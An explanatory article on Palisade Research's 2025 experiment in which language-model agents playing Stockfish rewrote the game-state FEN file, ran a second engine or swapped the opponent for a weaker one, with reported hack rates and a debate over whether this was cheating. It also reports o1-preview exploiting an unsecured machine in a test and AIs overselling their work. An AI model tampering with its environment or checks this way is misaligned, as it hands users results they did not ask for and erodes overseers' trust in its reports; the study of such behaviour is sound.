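# Language-model agents that altered the stored board to beat a chess engine

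## Chess engines, agents and the file that stores the board

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, reported an experiment in which language models played chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, and Palisade told them to win. Some of them rewrote the file that stored the position, or interfered with Stockfish itself, instead of trying to win by finding better moves. Many commentators called this cheating. Others replied that the models had used the computer they were given to reach the goal they were given.

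Much of the argument depends on facts about software that have little to do with AI, such as how a program stores a chess game between moves.

### Agents and reasoning models

A language model is a program that takes text and produces more text to follow it. It does nothing else by itself, so if a user asks it to delete a file, it can only write about deleting one.

An agent is a language model that can run commands and see their results. A much simpler program sends the model the task, and the model replies with a command. The program runs the command on a computer, adds the output to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model, which writes its next command. This loop repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the number of steps reaches a limit.

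The agent sends its commands to a command line, the text interface of an operating system. There it can list, read and overwrite files, and start or stop other programs, as far as its account's permissions allow. Whoever sets up the computer chooses these permissions. They are separate from the instructions in the prompt (the text that sets the task), so an agent may be able to change a file that nobody mentioned to it.

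An agent of this kind also submits its chess moves by running commands. On a chess website, the server holds the board and rejects illegal moves, such as moving a rook diagonally. If the board is instead stored in a file on the same machine as the agent, and the agent can write to that file, it can change the position without any such check.

Accounts of the 2025 games distinguish reasoning models from earlier chat models. Both start as networks that learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then tune a chat model with sample answers and human ratings, and the tuned model starts answering immediately. A reasoning model also goes through heavy reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning is a form of trial and error in which a score strengthens whatever led to success. The resulting model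 works through a problem in writing before it answers, often trying one approach, finding a fault in it and starting on another. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples.

*ChessArena* (2025), a set of chess tests for language models, found that banning intermediate reasoning "severely impairs" their strategic play. In its blindfold games, where models see only the list of moves, the reasoning models tried to reconstruct the board in their written reasoning.

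### How strong Stockfish is

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns the move it rates strongest. Stockfish is a free engine, first released in 2008 and maintained by volunteers. It searches through possible moves and the replies to them, discards lines that cannot affect the choice, and scores the positions it reaches with a small neural network. Since 2020 it has won every main event of the two best-known engine championships. In the most recent final of the older championship, TCEC, played between January and April 2026, it beat the engine Reckless with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal*.

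Chess measures strength with Elo ratings, which turn a gap between two players into a prediction. If the stronger player leads by D points, the weaker one's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. As of November 2026 the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer testing group, put Stockfish at about 3650 in games that allow 15 minutes for 40 moves.

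Stockfish's exact rating depends on the list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rated Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess and 3829 in another, and warned that a new engine's rating can change considerably early in testing. Version 19 was just entering CCRL's tests at the time. Stockfish's developers claim it gains up to 44 points over version 18. The 2025 experiments predate that release and these ratings, but Stockfish was already far stronger than any human.

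Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent years, has a rating of 2839. The formula gives him about one point per hundred games against an opponent at 3650. This estimate is rough because nobody has calibrated the engine lists against human ratings, but the results of actual matches between humans and engines are consistent with it. In 2014 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against a much older version of Stockfish. He had help from another engine in two games and an extra pawn in the other two, and he lost both halves.

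Language models in 2025 played chess far worse than Carlsen. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, comfortably beat an opponent that picked its moves at random. The testers then tried four reasoning models against Dragon, an engine with adjustable strength. All four played against its lowest setting, and the two that faced a range of settings mostly met ones rated between 250 and 750, which is beginner level. By the rating formula, a player rated 750 would take one point from Stockfish in roughly 18 million games. The formula was never meant for such large gaps, so that number is only a rough indication of the difference in strength.

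Many models also struggled to play legal chess. *ChessArena* reported that some chose illegal moves more than 5% of the time even when given a list of the legal ones. If such errors were independent, a model with a 5% error rate would get through a forty-move game without an illegal move about one time in eight.

In July 2025 Carlsen played ChatGPT to pass the time on a journey. El Periódico's *Magnus Carlsen reúne tres de las cuatro coronas mundiales de ajedrez* (2026) recounts that he lost no pieces, and that ChatGPT lost all its pawns, resigned, and then estimated his strength at 1800 to 2000. One casual game proves little, but the result is consistent with the measurements.

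Some later systems do play well. In October 2026 a Princeton group released Queen, a small language model that contains a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen is rated 2697, but that without the engine's network the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen is far smaller than the models in the 2025 tests, so the lower rating does not show how well those models play. Queen's strength came from the engine, and an agent with a command line can look for similar help by running an engine of its own.

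So an agent that had to beat Stockfish over the board in 2025, with its own moves, had practically no chance.

### A chess position as one line of text

A program that runs a chess game has to store the current position between moves. It can do this in a plain text file, called a game-state file. The position is usually written in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN). David Forsyth, a Scottish newspaper journalist, devised the original notation in 1883 so that players could record an adjourned game on paper. Steven Edwards adapted it for computers in 1993.

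The starting position looks like this:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

The long first block describes the board row by row, starting from Black's side, with a slash between rows. Small letters are Black's pieces and capitals are White's (n is a knight, since k is the king). A digit is a number of consecutive empty squares, so an 8 is an empty row. The next field is the side to move, here w for White. KQkq means that both players may still castle on either side. If a pawn had just advanced two squares, the dash would be replaced by the name of the square it passed over, which is needed for the *en passant* capture. The 0 is the number of single moves since the last capture or pawn move, used for the rule that ends games without progress, and the 1 is the number of the current move.

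Here is an invented position in the same notation:

`4k3/8/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQ - 0 1`

White has all its pieces and pawns, and Black has only a king. A patient beginner playing White would beat any opponent from this position, including Stockfish, because no move can save Black.

The line is valid notation, but it describes an impossible game. Its last number puts the game at move 1 with White to play, so nobody has moved, yet fifteen black pieces are missing. With larger counters, the position would be absurd but possible in principle, since White's knights could have captured all fifteen pieces and returned to their starting squares.

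FEN does not record the moves that led to a position. Even with an accurate FEN line, nobody can tell from the line alone whether the position has occurred three times, which would entitle a player to claim a draw.

### Why a program accepts an impossible position

A simple chess program can store its game as a line in such a file. When a player submits a move, the program reads the line, builds the board from it, checks that the move is legal on that board, makes the move and writes the new line back. It applies the rules of chess only when it checks the move. If someone changes the line between two moves, the program continues from the new line because it has no other record of the game to compare with it. A board edit is a change like this, made directly to the file instead of by playing a move.

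Common software does little to prevent it. The widely used Python library for writing chess programs, python-chess, can load positions that break the rules of chess and then play on in what its documentation, python-chess' *Core*, calls "pseudo-chess". It rejects a FEN line outright only if the line is malformed. A programmer can request a further check for faults such as a missing king, too many pieces or pawns on the back row. According to the documentation, a position may pass this check and still be one that no series of legal moves could reach. The invented position above has none of the faults this check looks for.

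Engines offer no better protection. Most of them communicate with other programs through the Universal Chess Interface, a protocol from 2000 for sending an engine a position and getting back a move. *Position Causes Stockfish and Komodo To Crash* (2020), a TalkChess discussion among engine programmers, quotes Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, one of the protocol's two designers, who wanted engines to be as simple as possible. He said of illegal positions: "This should not happen as the GUI has to take care of it." (The GUI is the program that displays the board and runs the game.) One participant thought this was the weak point of the design, because the official definition of a legal position is too cumbersome to implement properly. Another said that malformed lines and plain violations of the rules are easy to filter out, but that a well-formed position that no game could reach may be almost impossible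 to detect.

According to its developers' announcement, Stockfish 19 now stops with an error message when it receives invalid positions or commands. The announcement does not mention any check on how a position arose, and an engine that receives only the current position cannot check this.

In a setup like this, Stockfish does not keep the game-state file. It receives a position, searches for the best move and returns it. Editing the board therefore gives the engine a hopeless position without making it any weaker. The program that runs the game has to guard against such edits. It could keep the full list of moves and replay it from the start, or store the board where the players' accounts cannot write.

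### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Researchers use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal terms of an objective without producing the outcome its author intended. The objective may be a score, an automatic test or a written request.

Most of the older examples involve scores and tests. In 2016, an OpenAI system learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners found that it could collect points by circling through the same three targets, and it never finished the race. GenProg, a program that repaired other software by evolving candidate fixes, was tested on making a program's output match a file of trusted answers. It passed by deleting the file. This is closer to editing a stored chess board than the boat example is, because GenProg altered a file that the check depended on.

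Reward hacking is often used as a synonym, but it has a narrower meaning worth keeping. In reinforcement learning, a program computes a number, called the reward, after each attempt, and training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more common. A system hacks its reward when it earns a high one without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Joar Skalse and colleagues gave this a formal definition in 2022. It compares the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, with the proxy they use in its place. The proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the average total reward under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all possible ways of behaving, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance.

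The chess agents had no reward to increase. Nobody was training them during the games, so nothing they did there changed their networks. They had an instruction in a prompt. A reward changes a model during training, whether or not the model has any information about it, while a model has to interpret an instruction, along with the rest of the prompt, when it acts. The remedies also differ, because a designer who has chosen a bad reward needs a better measure and more training, while someone who has written a vague instruction can rewrite it. General accounts of reward hacking still tend to list the chess games as examples.

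The behaviour may still be connected to how the models were trained. Reasoning models learn from problems where they earn a reward by passing an automatic check, and a model rewarded for passing checks by any available route might carry that habit over to chess. The games alone are not enough to test this hypothesis.

Specification gaming is the better label for a board edit, but its definition depends on the task author's intention. Anyone who applies the term to the chess agents therefore assumes that the instruction to win meant winning by legal moves. Some tests for an exploit leave intention out and look for a software bug or a broken rule.

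## What the 2025 chess study did and found

Palisade Research built the chess games to test a hypothesis about training. Its researchers expected reasoning models to push past obstacles more often than earlier models, even where people would prefer that they stopped, according to its later fundraising post, *Help keep AI under human control*.

Dmitrii Volkov, Palisade's research lead, led the study, and Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, was a co-author. Palisade published it on 19 February 2025, after showing it to TIME. The details below come from news reports, later commentary and Palisade's own summary, and these accounts disagree in several places.

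### The setup

The February study tested seven models. Two were chat models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other five were reasoning models: o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, R1 from DeepSeek, and QwQ-32B-Preview from Alibaba. o1-preview was an early version of o1, released some months before it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*, an article on a preliminary test, quotes the instruction as "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine". The standard prompt also told the agents to look around before they started playing, and critics and defenders of the study have since argued over this detail. According to Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, the models always played Black, so Stockfish moved first. Moving first matters between equal players, but it made no practical difference here.

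The agents played through a command line that did not limit them to chess moves. Dataconomy's *These AI models would rather hack than play fair* (2025) describes a four-step loop in which the agent observed the game state, oriented itself by analysing it, decided what to do, and acted by sending a command.

Palisade also gave each model a scratchpad where it could write notes before its next action. The researchers read these notes to follow how a model arrived at a command. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its o1 models from users, so o1-preview's notes don't include everything it generated before writing them.

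The trials ran from 10 January to 13 February 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January and OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, so games with those models cannot have started before those dates. TIME reported hundreds of trials with each model, but other accounts give a total of 123 for o1-preview.

### One game, from a losing position to a resignation

In one game that TIME describes, o1-preview was losing and wrote in its scratchpad, "I need to completely pivot my approach." It then said its task was to "win against a powerful chess engine" and "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It edited the board to give itself a dominant position, and its opponent resigned.

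The program that runs the game decides whether an engine like Stockfish resigns when the engine's score for the position is bad enough. The engine returns this score along with its move, in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

A log from Palisade's preliminary test shows how o1-preview made use of this. The programmer Simon Willison copied part of it to his blog. The model planned to replace the contents of a file called `game/fen.txt` with a position in which Black had "a decisive advantage greater than +500 centipawns", so that the engine would resign. Five hundred centipawns is about the value of a rook. The figure suggests that the game program resigned on Stockfish's behalf once it was that far behind. In Willison's copy, the command wrote this line into the file:

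`6k1/592/8/8/8/8/8/7K b - - 8 1`

The top row has Black's king near the corner, the bottom row has White's king in the corner, and the b means it is Black's turn. Nearly all the other pieces are gone. The second row cannot be right as printed, since a row has eight squares and 5, 9 and 2 add up to sixteen. It is probably a copying error for 5q2, which would put a black queen beside Black's king. A queen is worth about nine pawns, so the position would easily clear the threshold. The same command that wrote the line then queried the game program for the state of the game.

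Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* quotes scratchpad notes with the same plan, in which o1-preview proposed to "set up a position where the engine evaluates its position as worse", which would cause it to resign. An agent can win this way without delivering checkmate if it makes the stored position bad enough for the engine.

As the title of that article suggests, some coverage tied the behaviour to losing. BGR's *AI like ChatGPT o1 and DeepSeek R1 might cheat to win* (2025) likewise reported that reasoning models were more likely to cheat when they were behind. The game in TIME fits that description, but the log on Willison's blog does not clearly fit it. In that log, o1-preview wrote that the engine was strong and that a direct approach "might not be sufficient". Palisade's researchers thought the word "powerful" in the prompt might have been enough to trigger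 the behaviour, according to The Decoder. None of these accounts compares the rate of hacking in lost positions with the rate in level ones, so the evidence for a link to losing comes from individual games.

### Second engines and replaced engines

Most of the headlines were about the board edits, but BGR describes two other methods that o1-preview tried. In one, the agent started its own copy of Stockfish and asked it for moves. This leaves the stored position unchanged, every move legal and the opponent at full strength. It is also what chess organisers usually mean by computer cheating, since almost every tournament bans human players from consulting an engine during a game.

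A second engine does not guarantee a win. If two copies of Stockfish play with the same settings and time limit, the rating formula predicts an even score, and many of the games would be draws. An agent that consults the second engine only after reaching a lost position would still lose. To beat Stockfish this way, an agent would have to give its own copy more time or better settings than its opponent had.

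In the other method, engine replacement, the agent tried to swap the opponent's program for a weaker one, which BGR calls a dummy version. The board stays accurate and both sides make legal moves, but the agent no longer faces the opponent that Palisade Research named in the task. Palisade describes the outcome as "disabling its opponent entirely". Engine replacement needs more access than a board edit, because the agent has to find the program that supplies the opponent's moves and have permission to change either that program or the setting that points to it.

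The rates that newspapers reported count all of these attempts together, so when TIME reports that o1-preview "tried to cheat" in 37% of its games, that does not mean it edited the board in 37% of them. The published accounts do not divide the total among the three methods, so a reader who accepts help from a second engine but objects to a rewritten board cannot tell how often that happened.

### The February figures

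In the February study, o1-preview attempted a hack in 37% of its runs and won by hacking in 6% of them, according to TIME. R1 attempted one in 11% of its runs and never won. None of the other five models attempted a hack without hints from the researchers, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when given them.

BGR reports that o1-preview lost all 71 games it played without hacking and won seven of the 52 in which it tried to hack. Seven wins in 123 total runs is the 6% that TIME reported.

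The 52 is harder to explain, because it is 42% of 123 runs, while 37% would be 45 or 46 runs. The numbers would agree if the 37% left out the seven winning runs, since 45 plus 7 is 52, but BGR does not say that it does, and the gap may be an error. On either count, only about one attempt in seven led to a win.

Most of o1-preview's attempts failed, and the reports do not explain why. Possible causes include a second engine failing to secure a win and the game program rejecting a malformed line in the position file. The 37% attempt rate is evidence about what the model tends to try, while the 6% success rate depends heavily on how well it carried out the attempts.

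### The August revision

Palisade later revised the study. Philip Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, takes his figures from a version dated 27 August 2025 and treats them as replacing those reported in the press. The main change was the addition of o3, a newer OpenAI reasoning model. It hacked in 88% of its runs, and all its wins came from hacking. Ward reports that o1-preview hacked in 36% of 123 runs.

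| Model | February 2025, according to TIME | August 2025 revision, according to Ward |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 37% attempted a hack; 6% won by one | 36% of 123 runs attempted a hack |
| o3 | not in the study | 88% hacked; no normal wins |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% attempted a hack; none won | no figure given |
| o1 and o3-mini | no attempts | no attempts, but more failures to operate the environment |
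| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | only after hints | only after a change of prompt |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | no attempts without hints | no figure given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not in the study | hacked on the default prompt (disputed) |

The two sets of figures differ mainly because they cover different models. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, two months after the first version of the study, so the February press reports could not include it. Palisade Research presents the o3 games as a replication with "a larger effect size". In its summary, it calls the earlier model o1, but the February rates are for o1-preview, and o1 made no attempts.

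Ward does not explain why the figure for o1-preview fell from 37% to 36%. BGR's February counts and Ward's August figure both give 123 runs, which suggests that Palisade was still describing the same games. If so, relabeling a single game could account for the difference, because 45 out of 123 rounds to 37% and 44 rounds to 36%. The difference does not affect any conclusion about the model.

The o3 result matters much more because hacking is now the usual outcome for at least one model. In February, even the model that hacked most often did so less than half the time. But as OpenAI's models got newer, the rate fell from about 36% for o1-preview to zero for o1 and o3-mini, then rose to 88% for o3.

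The results also do not divide cleanly between reasoning models and chat models. In a post quoted by BGR, Palisade suggested that reinforcement learning on difficult tasks was a key reason for the behaviour, because it "rewards creative and relentless problem-solving strategies". Five of the seven models in February were reasoning models, and three of those five attempted no hacks without hints. Reinforcement learning of this kind may make hacking more likely, but on this evidence it does not make hacking inevitable. The models also differ in size, maker and whatever safety training they received, and the study did not vary any of these on its own.

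### The disagreement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in late February 2025, can answer with or without first reasoning in writing. Ward reports that it hacked on the default prompt even though Palisade ran it with the reasoning mode off, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not hacked on that prompt. He considers this the clearest case in the study. He thinks the training that produced the reasoning mode still affects the model when the mode is off.

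A commenter defending the study reported the opposite in an online discussion. They listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 as models that showed none of the hacking behaviours, and added that no version of Claude cheated at chess. The comment also mentions the o3 results, so it draws on more than the February study.

Neither account says how many runs Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, and they could differ because one person counted a few attempts that the other overlooked. Ward cites a version of the study by date, which gives his account some weight, but the commenter was also familiar with the experiment. If Ward is right, a model can keep the tendency even when it does not reason in writing first. Otherwise, the main example of this is gone, and every model that hacked without hints was writing out its reasoning.

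### Weaknesses in the numbers

Palisade left some early results out of the study. In the preliminary test that The Decoder reported, o1-preview hacked in all five runs. According to TIME, the researchers excluded the early data because hacking rates were higher in preliminary tests and then fell. At the published rate of 37%, five hacks in five runs would happen by chance less than once in a hundred tries, so something about the model or the setup had probably changed. Leaving out the early runs avoids averaging two different systems, but it also means that the published rate describes o1-preview after the change, when hacking had become less common.

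Volkov suggested that OpenAI might have tightened the model's safeguards, and might have tightened them further for o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI declined to comment, so this is a guess. TIME reported that nobody outside the company could tell whether any change was a narrow fix for this kind of test or a broader change in the models. If it was a narrow fix, the zeros are weak evidence of what o1 does on other tasks.

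A company that hosts a model can make changes of this kind at any time without telling its users. Ladish called the figures approximate for that reason and complained that "your subject can silently change without telling you". Even if the model stays the same, chance makes a rate of 37% from 123 runs uncertain by eight or nine percentage points in either direction, so a second laboratory that ran the same test a month later and got 30% would not have contradicted Palisade.

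Heavy demand for R1 during the trials made DeepSeek's service unstable. Volkov said the researchers could not give R1 as much time to think as o1-preview had, so the study probably underestimates how often R1's hacks would succeed. Anyone with enough hardware can rerun R1 without DeepSeek's servers, because the company published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with o1-preview.

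The zero hacking rates for o1 and o3-mini are hard to interpret because, as Ward reports, both models had an elevated rate of environment failures, meaning runs in which the agent did not manage to operate the game properly. An agent that cannot get the game program to accept its commands never gets the chance to edit a file. Some of the zeros may therefore come from models that would have hacked if they had got further, and the study cannot distinguish these from models that could have hacked but did not. A hundred clean runs with no hacks would rule out a true rate much above 3%, but if many of those runs failed, the evidence is much weaker.

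Ward reports that judges disagreed about whether the agent had attempted a hack in up to a quarter of the runs. Some disagreement is to be expected, because an agent has to inspect its surroundings to find out how to make a move. Reading the game's files might therefore be the first step of a hack or an innocent search for instructions. An agent might also write a plan for a board edit and never carry it out.

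The disagreement makes the low figures the least certain. If a quarter of o1-preview's games were disputed, about 30 would be in doubt, compared with the roughly 45 that Palisade counted as attempts. R1's 11% could fall to almost zero or rise severalfold. The o3 result is more secure, because even if a quarter of its runs were disputed and all of those had been wrongly counted as hacks, o3 would still have hacked in 63% of its runs.

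All of these rates come from one task. Repeating it 123 times gives a fair idea of how often o1-preview tried to hack this game under this prompt, but it gives no information about a different game, a programming job or a booking system. The rate also depended on the prompt's wording. Ward notes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from never hacking to hacking when the prompt emphasized the opponent's strength more.

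## The view that the agents cheated

Palisade Research writes in its fundraising post that AI agents "sometimes cheat at chess by hacking their environment". Jeffrey Ladish defended this description in an online discussion of the study. He agreed that editing a game file, replacing an opponent or asking an engine for moves is not always cheating, and that the experiment left some ambiguity, but he still considered the agents' behaviour much closer to cheating than to fair play.

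Others on his side made weaker claims. One thought the behaviour was clearly specification gaming and had no interest in assigning blame. Another defended only the word "hacking". An argument for Palisade's view can therefore support one of these milder labels even if it doesn't show that the agents cheated.

### Rules that every chess player knows

Ladish's main reason was that people play nearly all chess games under one well-defined set of rules, and that the models know these rules. It is hard to doubt that they know them, since language models train on an enormous amount of writing about chess. Models did sometimes choose illegal moves in the *ChessArena* tests, but a model that moves a bishop wrongly has probably lost track of the board, whereas an agent that overwrites the position file isn't trying to make a move.

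People who ask for a game of chess rarely mention the rules. A father who tells his daughter to beat her uncle at chess doesn't add that she mustn't move the pieces while her uncle is in the kitchen, but he would still call it cheating if she moved them. By the same reasoning, Palisade didn't have to forbid board edits for them to count as cheating.

The study's main critic in the discussion replied that the rules of chess are the same in a tournament as in a puzzle where the chess is a distraction and the solution lies elsewhere. Knowing the rules therefore can't help an agent work out which of the two it is facing.

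This is correct, but Ladish's argument also works as a claim about frequency, since most people who ask someone to win at chess want a win by legal moves. If 95 out of 100 do, an agent with no other information should put the odds at 19 to 1 in favour of an ordinary game. The two readings would be equally probable only if the details of the setup were 19 times as likely in a puzzle as in an ordinary game.

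Critics can point to several such details, including the command line, the advice to look around and an opponent that no language model could beat. One defender answered that an agent working on a computer normally has access to the files around it, and that the prompt drew attention to only one of them, `game.py`. That is a fair answer about the files, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want a language model to play a hopeless game. The figure of 95 is also an assumption about chess requests in general, and the share may well be lower for agents with a command line. The known rules give the agent a good reason to assume an ordinary game, but the setup weakens that reason, and nobody has measured by how much.

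Another defender offered to bet that if ten random people heard a description of the experiment without the words "cheating" or "hacking", more than half would say that the agent had cheated. Public opinion is relevant, since what counts as cheating depends largely on what the people around a game accept. But ten people are too few. Even if 60% of the public thought the agent had cheated, more than a third of ten-person samples would not have a majority saying so.

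The argument from known rules also fits some of the agents' methods better than others. Editing the board bypasses the rules of play altogether. Getting help from a second engine breaks only a competition rule, which the international chess federation, FIDE, lists separately from the basic rules of play. Replacing the opposing engine breaks no rule about how the pieces move, although most players would object to having their opponent swapped for a weaker one.

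### The models that left the game alone

Ladish also pointed out that most models did not hack under the default prompt. If the prompt had plainly asked for hacking, more than two of the seven models in the February study should have tried it.

The models had the same instructions, so the prompt alone can't explain why o1-preview hacked and o1 didn't. Ladish thought the models differed in how strongly they were motivated to do what the user intended, as opposed to whatever a grader would count as success. He doubted that they had different ideas of what the user wanted. He expected the models that hack most at chess to also exploit faulty tests most in programming, which other researchers could check.

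However, a model that doesn't edit the board may not have noticed the shortcut. Before editing the board, an agent has to get the game program running, discover that the position is in a file it can change, and realise that the program will accept whatever the file contains. Only an agent that has done all this and then goes back to playing moves has rejected the shortcut.

An attempt rate alone doesn't distinguish an agent that turned down a hack from one that never noticed it was possible. R1 attempted a hack in 11% of its runs. If it noticed a shortcut in only 15 of every 100 runs, it tried to use one in nearly three quarters of those runs, but if it noticed one in 90, it turned the shortcut down almost nine times out of ten. A better measure would divide the number of attempts by the number of runs in which the agent had found a way to hack. Palisade says it publishes its transcripts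 and code, so an outside researcher could try to count these runs.

There is little evidence that the abstaining models were respecting the rules. The zeros for o1 and o3-mini may come partly from failed runs, or from the tighter safeguards that Volkov suspected. If safeguards are the cause, the zeros mostly reflect what OpenAI had trained these models not to do, and are poor evidence of how a model without that training would read the prompt.

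GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are more informative because they started hacking once the prompt put more emphasis on the opponent's strength. The new wording gave them a stronger reason to expect ordinary play to fail, and Ward does not mention any added information about files. If the emphasis was the only change, both models could find a shortcut, and they tried it despite the rules of chess once they had a reason to look. But TIME describes the researchers as dropping hints, so the wording may have revealed more than Ward's summary suggests.

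Counting the models that didn't hack also became less persuasive after Palisade added o3, which hacked in 88% of its runs. A critic could say that o3 understood the situation better than the weaker models and realised that it was facing a puzzle. One defender accepted that this might be true of the older models, but predicted that newer and stronger models with less of a reputation for reward hacking would hack much less often than o3. If so, a better understanding of the situation could not be what made o3 hack. The same defender noted that o3 hacked even when Palisade removed the advice to look around, so that advice can't have been the whole cause.

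Even if a model saw the shortcut and deliberately left it alone, that would not settle whether the others cheated. The critic claimed only that an agent could reasonably read the task as a puzzle, and two careful people can read the same vague request differently. The abstaining models show that the prompt did not force models to hack, which few critics would dispute.

### The boat that circled for points

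One of the study's defenders raised the case of the CoastRunners boat because the critics seemed to be applying a new standard to chess. Nobody had called it unfair when researchers said the boat was gaming its specification by circling for points. The term "specification gaming" implies nothing about motives, so it can apply to o1-preview even if the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Palisade accused its models of malice, but the critic's objection did not depend on malice, and the critic restated it without mentioning motives. Anyone can produce as many unwanted results as they like by giving bad enough instructions. An unwanted result is informative about the agent only if the instructions were good enough for a competent agent to get the task right.

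The defender agreed that people can produce examples of specification gaming at will and that most would be uninteresting. The defender found the chess games interesting because they seemed close to the point where instructions become too poor for current models to follow well. The defender could not have confidently predicted what the models would do. The study had helped persuade the defender that careless instructions can easily lead to specification gaming, and that preventing it on most low-stakes tasks doesn't take enormous effort.

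The case against the chess agents is in one respect stronger than the case against the boat program. Nobody could have explained to the boat program that they wanted it to finish the race. A language model can read an explanation and already knows a lot about why people play chess, so it is more reasonable to expect it to work out what the user wants.

But it was obvious what the boat's designers wanted. The intended outcome is less obvious in Palisade's games, which were a honeypot, a test that leaves a shortcut open to see whether the model takes it. A member of the team wrote that they had expected models to rewrite the board file if they had no other way to win. Palisade had no use for a chess victory in itself, so the intended outcome is what an imaginary user would want if they gave the same prompt in earnest. Most people would probably imagine someone who wanted a real game. On that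 assumption, "specification gaming" is a fair description of the board edits. The boat comparison doesn't support the word "cheating", because a person who cheats normally knows that they are breaking a rule, and nobody thinks the boat knew this.

### Loose instructions in ordinary use

Several defenders thought the behaviour mattered whatever people called it, because users will give agents command-line access along with hurried or forceful instructions, and some of those agents will do things the user never wanted. One defender admitted to telling an agent several times not to stop no matter what.

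Ladish similarly told TIME that the chess behaviour "is cute now" but will be much less so in systems that match or exceed human abilities in strategically important areas. TIME gave the example of an AI assistant that tries to book a table at a full restaurant and exploits a weakness in the booking system to displace other diners.

That example is hypothetical, but there is some evidence from outside the chess games. TIME reports that in OpenAI's tests before o1-preview's release, the model exploited a flaw in the company's systems to bypass a test challenge. One defender of the chess study added that the machine for one exercise had failed to start, and that the model got the solution through a controlling machine that had accidentally been left unsecured. Nobody had set a trap, but this was a cybersecurity exercise, so finding weaknesses in computers was the kind of thing the model was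 supposed to do.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* concerns more everyday use of AI. It reports that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and cheat, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. This is one researcher's experience, with no measured rate, but it fits the chess results, in which the agents faced an opponent they had almost no chance of beating.

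A common complaint about the study is that its setup was contrived, since hardly anyone would ask an agent to play chess through a command line with the board in an open file. One defender considered this the strongest objection and answered that researchers do measure how well language models play chess. The defender would not have been surprised if someone had announced that o3 was remarkably good at chess, then withdrawn the claim when others could not reproduce it in a more secure setup. Another commenter thought this unlikely because a win after one or two moves would look suspicious. Board edits that make the engine resign immediately probably would look suspicious, but an agent that took its moves from a second engine would play games of normal length, and a researcher who checked only the results and the moves could easily miss this.

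The step from chess to restaurant bookings is harder to defend. One commenter compared the study to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter pressed volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Few people dismiss those results because the experimenter insisted, and the commenter thought the chess results shouldn't be dismissed because of a leading prompt either. But Milgram's volunteers believed they were hurting someone. An agent that edits a chess file on a test computer hurts nobody, whereas the diners in TIME's example would lose their table. A model might edit the chess file but refuse to take the diners' table, and the chess games can't show whether it would.

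Palisade Research acknowledges that most current research on model behaviour produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions but leave much unknown about when and why.

The argument from ordinary use is still a good reason to study the behaviour, whether or not the agent did anything wrong, because anyone who gives an agent a task needs to know how it might get the result. One defender argued that a person who asked whether o3 had done any hacking to get its results, and was told no, would have been lied to. A researcher comparing the chess strength of different models would need an honest answer to that question even if they thought o3's solution was legitimate.

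## The view that the agents solved the problem they were given

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to the study soon after TIME reported it. He thought it was "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a language model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it completed the task with "the moves available to it", which he took to include rewriting the board. López quotes the remark in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* and finds it more credible than Palisade's interpretation.

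Some people who read about the games in the news also took this view. Schneier (2025) wrote in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* that the models sometimes resorted to cheating. The first reader to comment on his post replied that the models had "correctly deduced the real game they were involved in and won".

### What the computer allowed

Bergstrom objects to both the word "cheating" and the experiment. A person who cheats knowingly breaks a rule to gain something, and Bergstrom thinks it is a mistake to attribute that to a language model. If he is right, the word would be wrong even for a model that edited the board after Palisade had forbidden it.

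He objects that the agents did what the task asked with the means Palisade gave them. A program looking for a path through a maze may go through a wall that the programmer forgot to mark on the map. The programmer would correct the map, and it would be odd to accuse the program of anything. In the same way, Palisade decided what the agents' commands could do, and those commands could change the stored position.

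But a move can be available without being allowed. A chess player can reach across the table and take away the opponent's queen, but that isn't a move in the game. The maze program has only its map, so it can't make this distinction. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about which moves count in chess. Bergstrom's objection is therefore strongest if the task wasn't an ordinary game of chess, and the remark that López quotes includes no argument for that.

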